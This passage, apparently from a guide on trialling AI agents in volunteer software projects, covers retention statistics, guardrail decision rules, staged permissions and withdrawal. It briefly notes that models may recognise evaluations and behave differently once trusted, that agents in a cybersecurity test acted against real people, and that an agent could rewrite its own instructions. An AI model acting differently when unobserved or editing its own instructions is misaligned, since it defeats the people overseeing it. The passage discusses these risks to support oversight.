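Here τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across projects, and s is the standard error of the project's own result. Suppose retention falls by 12 points in the one-year trial with 60 newcomers per group, where s is 7.3 points. Across many projects, the average effect is a one-point fall and τ is 3 points. The project's own result then gets a weight of 0.14, and the estimated effect for the project becomes a fall of 2.6 points, with an interval from about an 8-point fall to a 3-point rise.

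The interval is far narrower than the project could get from its own data alone, but it still includes a five-point fall. The model also assumes that the project resembles the others. If the agent drove away 12 in every 100 newcomers there, the model would attribute most of that loss to chance. Even if the average and τ were known exactly, an agent whose average effect was a one-point fall would cause a fall of more than five points in about one project in eleven.

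It is hard to estimate how much an effect varies between communities. Warncke-Wang and colleagues had 244,060 accounts on 27 wikis, and letting the effect on first edits differ between wikis did not improve their model enough to justify the added complexity. They note that finding such differences takes several large wikis and substantial variation. Failing to find them in a dozen small projects would be very weak evidence that the effect is the same in each.

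Russo suggests measuring an agent's waits during a fixed trial in the project where it will work and comparing them with people's waits there. Russo hypothesizes, but has not yet tested, that these measurements would predict later problems, such as abandoned pull requests, better than the agent's benchmark scores or its record elsewhere.

### Early signs in place of retention

An evaluator who can't wait six months may want to use signs that appear in the first few weeks. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes how to combine several early signs into a prediction of the late outcome. The evaluator uses older records to learn how the signs relate to returning, uses each trial newcomer's signs to predict that person's chance of returning, and compares the average prediction in the two groups.

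The comparison gives the right answer under three conditions:

- Nothing that affects the outcome also determines who gets the agent, apart from characteristics the analysis adjusts for. Drawing lots takes care of this.
- The agent affects retention only through the early signs. If it also makes the project feel impersonal, and no sign reflects that, the prediction leaves out the harm.
- Newcomers with the same signs and background return equally often in the old records and in the trial.

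Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training program in California. They set aside the long-term results for one location, Riverside, and predicted them using early results there and records from three other locations. Predictions based on employment, earnings and welfare payments in the first six quarters came close to the program's actual effect over nine years. The standard error for employment was 35 percent smaller than when they used the long-term data directly. Matching that precision with the long-term data alone would take more than twice as many people.

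An agent can easily break the link that such a prediction relies on. Suppose that half of a project's newcomers used to revise their first pull request after feedback. Of those who revised, 30 percent returned, compared with 10 percent of the rest, so retention was 20 percent. An agent then coaches newcomers through their revisions, and 70 percent revise. If the return rates for both groups stayed the same, retention would rise to 24 percent. But revising used to take persistence and usually a conversation with a maintainer, and with the agent's help it requires neither. If the return rate among those who revise drops to 15 percent and the rate for the rest stays at 10 percent, retention falls to 13.5 percent.

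*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) uses the term "surrogate paradox" for this kind of reversal, in which the early sign improves while the late outcome gets worse. Athey and colleagues give the example of clickbait. Clicks on informative advertisements may predict purchases, but a misleading advertisement attracts clicks from people who buy nothing. Adding a second sign, such as time spent on the seller's site, reduces the error. For newcomers, an evaluator could also record whether they exchanged messages with a person and whether they took up another issue.

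Using more signs makes the method more plausible but doesn't prove that it works. As long as the old records don't include the agent and the trial doesn't include the late outcome, no test can show whether all three conditions hold. To find out whether the method works, the evaluator has to follow some newcomers until the late outcome can be measured.

Online companies have the most experience with this problem. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. Most thought an effect seldom changes direction over time. In 95 percent of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. The experts also found it hard to improve on the simplest early sign, a short-term version of the outcome itself. For a project, that would mean using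 one-month retention in place of six-month retention.

Reversals were more common when a platform changed the quality of what people saw, and adding an agent is a similar change. When Facebook removed some quality filters for a random group of users, they were more active after a month but less active after two years. An agent that answers every question with adequate but impersonal text might also increase activity at first and reduce it later. The experts also warned that an early sign that works for one kind of change may mislead for another. Large platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year and can learn the difference from them, but a volunteer project may have none to learn from.

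### Looking at the results early

Maintainers will want to see results before a trial ends, but each additional look raises the probability of a false alarm. With five evenly spaced looks, each tested at the usual 5 percent level, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 14 percent.

*Samples in randomized clinical trials with interim analysis* (Saaibi Meléndez, Botero-Rodríguez and Rincón Rodríguez, 2023) describes corrections that the evaluator must plan before the trial. Pocock's method uses the same stricter threshold at every look. For five looks, it requires a p-value below about 0.016 and increases the trial by about 23 percent, from 906 to roughly 1,110 newcomers per group. The O'Brien-Fleming method makes stopping very hard at first and easier later, with a threshold of about 0.000005 at the first look and about 0.04 at the last. It adds 3 percent, or about 25 newcomers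 per group, so it suits a project that expects to finish the trial and wants protection against a disaster.

Neither method helps much with slow outcomes. If a trial recruits for six months and measures six-month retention, the first result arrives as the last newcomer joins, so checking retention early can't reduce how many newcomers meet the agent during recruitment. Early checks that might stop the trial have to use waiting times, tone and serious incidents instead.

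Early results can also reflect novelty. Maintainers may check an agent's first replies with unusual care, or newcomers may try it out of curiosity. Sigerson and colleagues cite a feature at Pinterest, the image-sharing site, that raised the number of daily users by 7 percent soon after launch but by only 2.5 percent in the long run. One platform at the workshop ignores the first few days of every experiment. Because a volunteer project moves more slowly, it might reasonably exclude the first month from its main analysis, as the studies of code review bots did. In a trial that recruits for six months, this would remove about a sixth of the newcomers from that analysis, but they should still count in the project's record of serious incidents.

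### When the model changes during the trial

Even a well-funded trial takes about a year, and most organizations will need longer. Suppose an organization has 80 projects, each with 120 newcomers a year. It can recruit 50 newcomers per project in five months, but then must wait six more months to see whether the last ones return.

AI companies replace their models faster than that. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and Fable 5.2 on November 9. A trial that started with Fable 5 on its release day and recruited for six months would still have been recruiting when Fable 5.2 came out, and its last retention results would arrive in June 2027. If an operator switched models every five months, every newcomer's six-month window would include at least one change.

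The operator can keep the old model for the whole trial if its supplier still offers it. This makes the result easier to interpret, but the result describes an agent that the project may no longer want to use. The operator can instead upgrade as usual and keep a comparison group without the agent. That trial measures the effect of an agent whose model is upgraded over time, which may be closer to what the project intends. However, it can't show which model caused a problem, and months of good results from the old model could obscure harm from a new one.

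Sigerson and colleagues describe the same difficulty with features that companies keep refining during long experiments. They list three questions for future research: how to infer the long-term effect of the final version, whether researchers can separate the effects of individual changes, and whether they can identify the important interactions between changes.

Some findings will probably hold up better than others when the model changes. If newcomers stop arriving because the agent takes every beginner issue, they are unlikely to return under a more capable model with the same permission. Results about mistakes, tone or reactions to rejection depend more on the model and its instructions. The evaluator should therefore record the model version with every interaction and repeat the staged tests after each change.

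For a few weeks after an upgrade, the project can also randomly assign tasks to the old and new models and compare outcomes that arrive quickly. If people answer half of newcomers' follow-up questions within two days, detecting a drop to 40% takes about 385 questions per model. A busy support forum could collect that many before the next upgrade, but a small project could not, and neither could measure by then whether the newcomers had stayed.

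## Deciding whether to expand, hold or withdraw permission

Maintainers often get mixed results from a trial. The agent may have fixed errors faster while reviewers spent more time on its work, and people who already like or dislike the agent can each cite the result that suits them. A community can avoid much of the argument over results by deciding before the trial which ones would lead it to expand, hold or withdraw the agent's permission.

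### A rule written before the trial

Technology companies face a similar problem when they test a new feature on a random share of their users. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe the rule at Spotify, the music-streaming company. Spotify releases a change only if it meets four conditions:

- At least one success metric, which measures something the change is supposed to improve, gets significantly better.
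- Every guardrail metric, which measures something the change must not harm by more than a stated margin, passes a non-inferiority test.
- No metric gets significantly worse.
- No check on the experiment itself fails.

A community could adapt the rule to an agent like this:

| Verdict | Results that lead to it |
|---|---|
| Expand by one step | The agent shows its benefit, the 95 percent interval for every guardrail stays within the margin, nothing on the list of serious acts has happened, and the trial itself was sound |
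| Hold | Any result that calls for neither of the other verdicts. The agent keeps its present permission until a fixed date, when it lapses unless the community renews it |
| Withdraw | The whole interval for a guardrail lies beyond the margin, or the agent has committed a serious act |

The community should name only one benefit, because each extra one gives a useless agent another chance to appear helpful. Spotify allows several but makes each test stricter to compensate. The benefit should be something people want, such as faster fixes for the errors they report, rather than the number of pull requests the agent opens.

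A single serious act, such as attacking a named person, is enough for any maintainer to suspend the agent, whatever its benefits. A trial without a serious act is necessary but not sufficient for expanding the permission, since 300 clean interactions are still compatible with a rate of one serious act per hundred interactions.

Checks on the trial can reveal harm as well as mistakes. Suppose software assigns newcomers at random and the trial ends with 1,000 in the comparison group but only 850 in the agent's group. A gap this large would occur by chance in about one in 2,000 trials. Some newcomers may have met the agent and left before the software counted them, in which case their absence is part of the agent's effect.

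### A case that ends in a hold

An organization hosts many software projects, and its agent proposes fixes to their documentation. A person merges each fix. The operator now wants the agent to merge them itself. The organization has compared newcomers and reviewers with and without the agent, and these are the invented results:

| Measure | Limit set in advance | Estimate | 95% interval | Result |
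|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported errors fixed within 30 days | Must rise | +12 points | +5 to +19 | Benefit shown |
| Newcomers who return | A fall of less than 5 points | −1 point | −4.5 to +2.5 | Passes |
| Reviewers' hours | A rise of less than 10% | +6% | −2% to +14% | Not shown |
| Serious acts | None | None | | No stop |

Retention passes because even the worst value in the interval, a fall of 4.5 points, is within the margin. Reviewers' hours do not pass because they may have risen by as much as 14 percent, so the verdict is to hold permission.

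The trial has not ruled out a level of harm that the organization said it would not accept, even though neither guardrail result is statistically significant (both intervals include zero). An evaluator who looked only for statistically significant harm would have let the agent expand. In the review-load example, reviewers were already using 83 percent of their time, so a 14 percent rise in load would lengthen the average wait for a review from 1.2 to 4.4 days.

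Schultzberg's *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics* distinguishes finding no evidence of harm from finding evidence of no harm. If approval requires only that a trial find no evidence of harm, an operator has an incentive to recruit as few people as possible, because small trials usually miss real harm. A non-inferiority test reverses that incentive, because a small trial gives a wide confidence interval that rarely stays within the margin. Medical regulators use the same standard. A European Medicines Agency guideline requires the whole 95 percent confidence interval to lie on the acceptable side of the margin.

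The stricter test needs a large sample, about 1,000 newcomers per group for a retention interval as narrow as the one in the table. Schultzberg reports that teams at Spotify often start by looking only for evidence of harm, and that almost all use non-inferiority tests within a year. Schultzberg also thinks the simpler test is much better than having no guardrails. A small project can use the simpler test if it describes the result accurately. Finding no evidence of harm is a reason to let an agent continue, but a poor reason to give it more power.

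An agent can also do harm that is statistically significant but within the margin. If retention had fallen by 2 points, with an interval from −3.5 to −0.5, the agent would pass the guardrail, but Spotify's rule would still block it because the metric got significantly worse. The community has to decide beforehand how to handle such cases. Refusing automatically would make the margin meaningless in a very large trial, which can detect a trivial loss, but approving automatically would mean accepting a loss that the trial has detected. A reasonable compromise is to hold, publish the estimate and ask the members whether the benefit is worth the loss.

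If the agent in the worked case truly adds 6 percent to reviewers' hours, the organization would need about eight times as much data for an 80 percent chance of showing that the rise is under 10 percent. It would be more sensible to reduce the extra work, for example by having the agent combine small fixes to the same page, and then run the trial again.

### Setting the margins

EMA says that no single rule can set the margin for every clinical situation, and that researchers must justify it on both clinical and statistical grounds. For a project, the equivalent is to start from what people can bear, and only then check whether a trial could measure it. An evaluator who starts from the number of available newcomers will be tempted to accept a ten-point fall because ruling out a smaller one would take too long.

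For review load, the best source is the reviewers, who may find it easier to give a number of pull requests than a percentage. In the survey of review costs by Rahman and colleagues, 30 of the 171 usable suggestions for team rules concerned volume, such as a limit on how many AI-written pull requests one contributor may have open. If reviewers say they could handle three a week from the agent, and each takes 30 minutes according to the time diaries, that comes to 1.5 hours a week, which would add 9 percent to the 16.7 hours they already work in the review-load example.

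The margin should depend on how much time reviewers have to spare, because the same percentage rise can be trivial in one project and damaging in another. A 10 percent rise in that example would more than double the average wait. If the reviewers were using only half of their time, the same rise would lengthen the average wait by less than a quarter.

Past variation is useful mainly for checking whether a margin is reasonable. If monthly reviewing hours often change by 15 percent without anyone noticing, a 1 percent margin is probably stricter than necessary. But ordinary variation averages out over time, and an agent's effect may not. A project whose monthly retention varies between 15 and 25 percent still keeps about 20 percent of its newcomers over time. If an agent lowers the average to 15 percent, the project keeps a quarter fewer, even though retention was already that low in some earlier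 months.

Margins should be tighter for harm that the project cannot undo. Reviewers' workload falls when an agent stops submitting work, but a newcomer who has left may never come back. It also helps to express the margin as a number of people, because members who would accept a five-point fall in the share of newcomers who return may feel differently once they see how many people that is. In a project with 120 newcomers a year, it means losing six people a year who would have returned.

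### When users gain and volunteers pay

Better documentation mostly helps readers, while reviewers do the extra work. Suppose an agent saves 10,000 readers two minutes each, about 333 hours in total, and adds 50 hours of work for five volunteer reviewers. The agent saves far more time than it adds, but the readers cannot give their saved time to the reviewers. If two of the five reviewers quit, the readers will eventually lose much more than they gained.

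Guardrails protect each group separately, so benefits to one group do not offset harm to another. The agent does not pass if it may increase reviewers' burden by more than the agreed margin, however much readers benefit. A company that profits from the software could change this result by paying someone to review the agent's work, which would free up volunteers' time in a way that users' gratitude does not.

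LLVM, a large project that makes tools for compiling software, gives priority to the people who do the work. Under its AI policy, a contribution must be worth more to the project than the time it takes to review. The policy describes the factors as "impossible to weigh objectively" and leaves the judgment to maintainers. It bans agents that act in the project's spaces without human approval, except for one bot that the project council approved after a public proposal. The bot uses language models, among other tools, to maintain a set of build files. LLVM will consider any future exceptions case by case.

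There is a case against leaving everything to maintainers, who may refuse help that users badly need because they dislike AI or value their own convenience above a beginner's access to the project. Future newcomers cannot vote, and most users never take part in these discussions. A retention guardrail partly protects future newcomers' interests, and the required benefit can reflect users' needs if the project asks what they are.

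Maintainers should still have the final say over expanding the agent's permission, because no rule can make volunteers keep working. The operator can supply data and argue for the agent, but should not have a vote or choose the margins. Somebody without a stake in the result should do the calculations. The community can overrule the written verdict if something unforeseen has happened, as long as it publishes its reasons along with the original rule.

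### Why harmless agents often fail

Adding guardrails protects more people but makes it harder for a good agent to pass. Suppose an organization adds waiting times and tone to retention and reviewers' hours, and designs each test so that an agent with no effect has a 90 percent chance of passing. If the four results are independent, the chance of passing all of them is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

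A harmless agent would therefore fail at least one guardrail about a third of the time. With the more usual 80 percent power, it would pass all four only 41 percent of the time. It must also show a benefit, which further lowers its chance of passing. Waiting times and reviewers' hours probably rise and fall together, which would make the true chance somewhat higher.

Extra guardrails do not make it easier for a harmful agent to pass. An agent that reduces retention by the full margin has at most a 2.5 percent chance of passing that test, and it cannot pass the whole rule more often than that. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore see no need to make guardrail tests stricter as their number grows. Instead, they raise the power of each test:

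power of each test = 1 − β / (G + 1)

Here G is the number of guardrails and β is the risk the community will accept of wrongly holding back an agent that brings the expected benefit and does no harm. With four guardrails and β at 20 percent, each test needs 96 percent power. This guarantees at least 80 percent power overall, whether or not the test results are correlated. A retention test with a five-point margin would then need about 1,760 newcomers per group instead of 1,005.

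Few communities can recruit as many people as the power calculation requires, so they should set guardrails only for specific ways the permission could do harm. They can monitor other outcomes for clear deterioration without requiring proof that those outcomes are unharmed. The power calculation is also a reason to treat a narrow failure as "not yet" rather than as a finding that the agent is dangerous.

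### What the trial did not test

Even if the documentation agent had passed every guardrail, the trial would not have shown how it performs with the permission its operator wants, because a person checked each change before it reached readers. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that 45.1 percent of merged agent pull requests had needed revisions from reviewers, most often to fix bugs. The share for documentation alone may differ, but results from reviewed changes reflect the work of both the agent and its reviewers.

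Letting the agent merge its own work could improve or worsen the measures. If reviewers spent the extra 6 percent of their hours approving fixes, as the operator might argue, the new permission would remove the extra work that kept the agent from passing. But reviewers would then have to find and repair mistakes after readers had seen them, and the trial provides no information about how long that takes.

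Before letting the agent merge changes by itself, the organization can extend the trial to estimate how often it would make mistakes. The agent marks each change it would have merged, and people who cannot see the marks review everything as usual. Suppose the agent marks 150 of 200 changes, and reviewers correct 30 of those, including 6 that would have misled readers. At that rate, one in 25 changes the agent merged by itself would mislead readers. The organization can also compare the time spent reviewing the 150 changes with the estimated time needed to repair the 30 after merging.

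This works only if reviewers actually examine the changes. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* found that 84 percent of agent pull requests in popular projects had no recorded review or were reviewed only by other agents, although maintainers may have read some without leaving a record. Documentation may get especially little attention. *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?* (Yamasaki, Joshua and colleagues, 2026) found 119 files that a person had edited after an agent. In 41 of them, the person deleted nothing, which could mean that the agent's text was good or that nobody had examined it. A second person should therefore recheck a random sample of approved changes. If approval turns out to be a formality, removing it may change little, but the trial will also have provided little evidence that the documentation was correct.

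The agent may also act differently once it has the power to merge. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) discusses how models increasingly recognize when they are being evaluated, which makes good conduct in a trial weaker evidence than it looks. Reviewers may stop reading the documentation once they know that the agent no longer waits for them, and volunteers who used to maintain it may find other things to do.

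### Small steps

Because a trial at one level reveals so little about the next, the next level should be as close as possible to the last and easy to reverse. The documentation agent could go through these steps:

| Step | What the agent may merge | How people check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spelling and broken-link fixes, after three days in which anyone can object | They read every change before it takes effect |
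| 2 | The same fixes at once, up to five a week | They read every change within a week |
| 3 | Any correction to an existing page, up to ten a week | They read a random half |

Documentation and simple cleanup are sensible tasks to permit first. When Rahman and colleagues asked reviewers about changes that had passed automatic tests, 66.9 percent were likely to accept an AI-written documentation change without further explanation, compared with 85.4 percent for a person's. For code reorganization meant to leave behavior unchanged, the figures were 19.7 and 52.3 percent. The survey's design probably exaggerates these gaps, but the ranking of the tasks is still a useful guide to which ones reviewers would accept an agent doing first.

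Software should enforce the limits, because labelling a pull request as documentation work doesn't reliably show which files it changes. Yamasaki and colleagues examined 1,478 agent pull requests classified as documentation work and found that 29 percent changed no documentation files. About another 22 percent changed both documentation and other files. The permission should therefore name the folders the agent may edit. A rule based on file types would be too broad, because many projects store their contributor guides, AI policies and instructions for agents in the same format as ordinary documentation. An agent with permission to edit every file in that format could rewrite its own instructions.

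*We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) also recommends releasing agents gradually to contain their risks, and running long-term studies such as randomized trials. The essay argues for gradual release but does not test whether it works better.

Small expansions can each cause an acceptable loss but add up to an unacceptable one. If each of four steps lowers retention by 2 points, every step could pass a five-point margin when compared with the one before, yet retention would fall from 20 to 12 percent. The evaluator should therefore keep a comparison group that has never had the agent and measure the total loss against it. If that is impossible, the community can set a total margin and divide it among the steps.

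### The cost of going slowly

The main objection to small steps is that they delay real help. If the documentation agent could fix ten errors a week by itself but only four under the present arrangement, a six-month delay would leave 156 more errors unfixed. Confusing documentation is one of the barriers that stop newcomers. A community that counts only the harm an agent might do will overlook the people harmed by refusing it permission.

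It is unclear how much approval delays an agent. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from each of the five agents it studied merged faster on average than people's, possibly because agents often get well-defined tasks. If approval takes only a few hours, removing it would benefit readers very little. But pull requests from four of the five agents also drew more comments than people's. This may be a reason to remove approval, if the comments are extra work for reviewers, or to keep it, if they catch problems.

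How much evidence a project needs before expanding an agent's permissions depends on how quickly harm appears and how easily the project can reverse it. A project can undo a bad merge in seconds, so a few weeks of careful checking may be enough for spelling fixes. But undoing a merge doesn't help a reader who has already followed the wrong instructions, and people an agent discourages rarely say so. Permission to close newcomers' pull requests should wait until the project has retention results, because the worst effect is slow and hard to reverse.

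The community can also reduce how much help people miss during a hold by letting the agent prepare fixes in batches, so that a reviewer approves twenty spelling corrections at once, or by recruiting readers to check the fixes. Each decision to hold should include an estimate of the help people are missing. If the expected harm is small and the backlog is large, that estimate may justify a wider margin in the next trial, though not in the one that just ended.

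### Another community or a new model

A good result in one community justifies a trial in another but doesn't replace it. Evidence about the agent's errors may carry over if the work is similar, but retention and review load depend more on the people involved. Communities may also set different margins, so the same effect can lead to different verdicts. A project with plenty of spare reviewing time might set a margin of 20 percent for reviewers' hours, and an interval from −2 to +14 percent would then pass.

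The wider literature on agents offers little help with such transfers. *Whose Good, Whose Place?* (Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles, 2026) surveyed 112 papers on agents meant to serve the public, in fields such as health and education. Only a quarter reported any real-world test, and 73 percent named no place where the system would be used. The survey relied on titles and abstracts, so it may have missed details in the full papers. Still, it suggests that researchers often claim benefits for communities they have not specified.

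A second community can usually start the agent one step below the level it reached in the first. If early measurements match those from the first community, a shorter trial may be enough to move the agent up. If they don't, the earlier success should have little influence on the decision.

A new model or a major change to the agent's instructions calls for a similar step down. People could go back to approving each of the agent's next 100 changes while the evaluator repeats the staged tests. For a minor update, the community might keep the permission and temporarily check every change after the agent makes it. The community should decide in advance which updates count as major, since the operator has an interest in calling them minor.

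### Monitoring and withdrawal

After an expansion, the project needs thresholds that trigger action without another debate. Suppose 4 percent of the agent's merged changes normally need repair, and people check 50 at random each month. The project returns the agent to human approval if six or more need repair. If the repair rate stayed at 4 percent, there would be about a 1.4 percent chance of this happening in any month, and about a 16 percent chance of it happening at least once in a year. If the rate tripled, the project would have a 56 percent chance of catching it in the first month and an 81 percent chance within two.

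A lower threshold would catch problems sooner but cause more false alarms. The project can tolerate some false alarms because returning to human approval is temporary and causes little disruption. Measures that change slowly, such as retention, also need a yearly review because monthly figures for a few newcomers vary too much to use as an alarm.

The right response to an alarm depends on its cause, which the alarm doesn't identify. Weber and Taneja distinguish three causes of a falling quality score: the agent may have become worse, the expert it imitates may have changed methods, or the scoring criteria may have shifted. In a documentation project, a jump in repairs might come from a new style guide or a more careful reviewer. Under their scheme, a demoted agent must meet the full promotion criteria again and receive new human authorization, whatever the cause.

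Withdrawing permission should be routine. Schultzberg reports that guardrails trigger rollbacks in 42 percent of experiments at Spotify. Volunteer communities may find it harder to reverse a decision if someone has argued for the agent in public, so it helps to grant permission for a fixed period and let it expire.

A project that suspends an agent's permission should also set conditions for restoring it. After agents took action against real people during one of its cybersecurity tests, AISI paused its highest-risk tests and committed to tightening controls on internet access, adding monitoring during the tests, and reassessing their design before resuming them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (October 1, 2026) reports that it had made the changes and could resume most of its testing. Because AISI had published its conditions, outsiders could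 compare what it did with what it had promised. A project should also publish its conditions, and someone other than the agent's operator should confirm that they have been met.

### Harm that remains after withdrawal

Some of an agent's effects remain after it is switched off. Its changes stay in the project, and people may need to recheck them. These changes are easy to list if the agent had its own account. The volunteers who used to do the work may also have left. The project can reduce that risk by reserving part of the work for people while the agent is active, so that someone still knows how to do it.

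Withdrawing an agent's permission may restore the retention rate for later newcomers, but it won't bring back those who have left. Suppose an agent lowers retention from 20 to 15 percent in a project that gets ten newcomers a month. If the project waits six months to see whether people return, another 60 will have arrived before it has a result for the first ten.

Some contributors leave after a rejection even when no agent is involved. Rahman and colleagues cite an earlier survey of people whose pull requests were not accepted, in which about 30 percent said the experience had demotivated them or discouraged them from contributing again. An agent that wrongly rejects many newcomers could quickly discourage people in the same way.

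To try to repair the damage, a maintainer can write to the newcomers whom the agent rejected, explain what happened and offer a human review of their work. If the maintainer writes to a random half of them first, the project can compare how many in each half return over the next few months and see whether the messages bring people back. Until a project has such evidence, it should set the retention margin as if no one who leaves will return.
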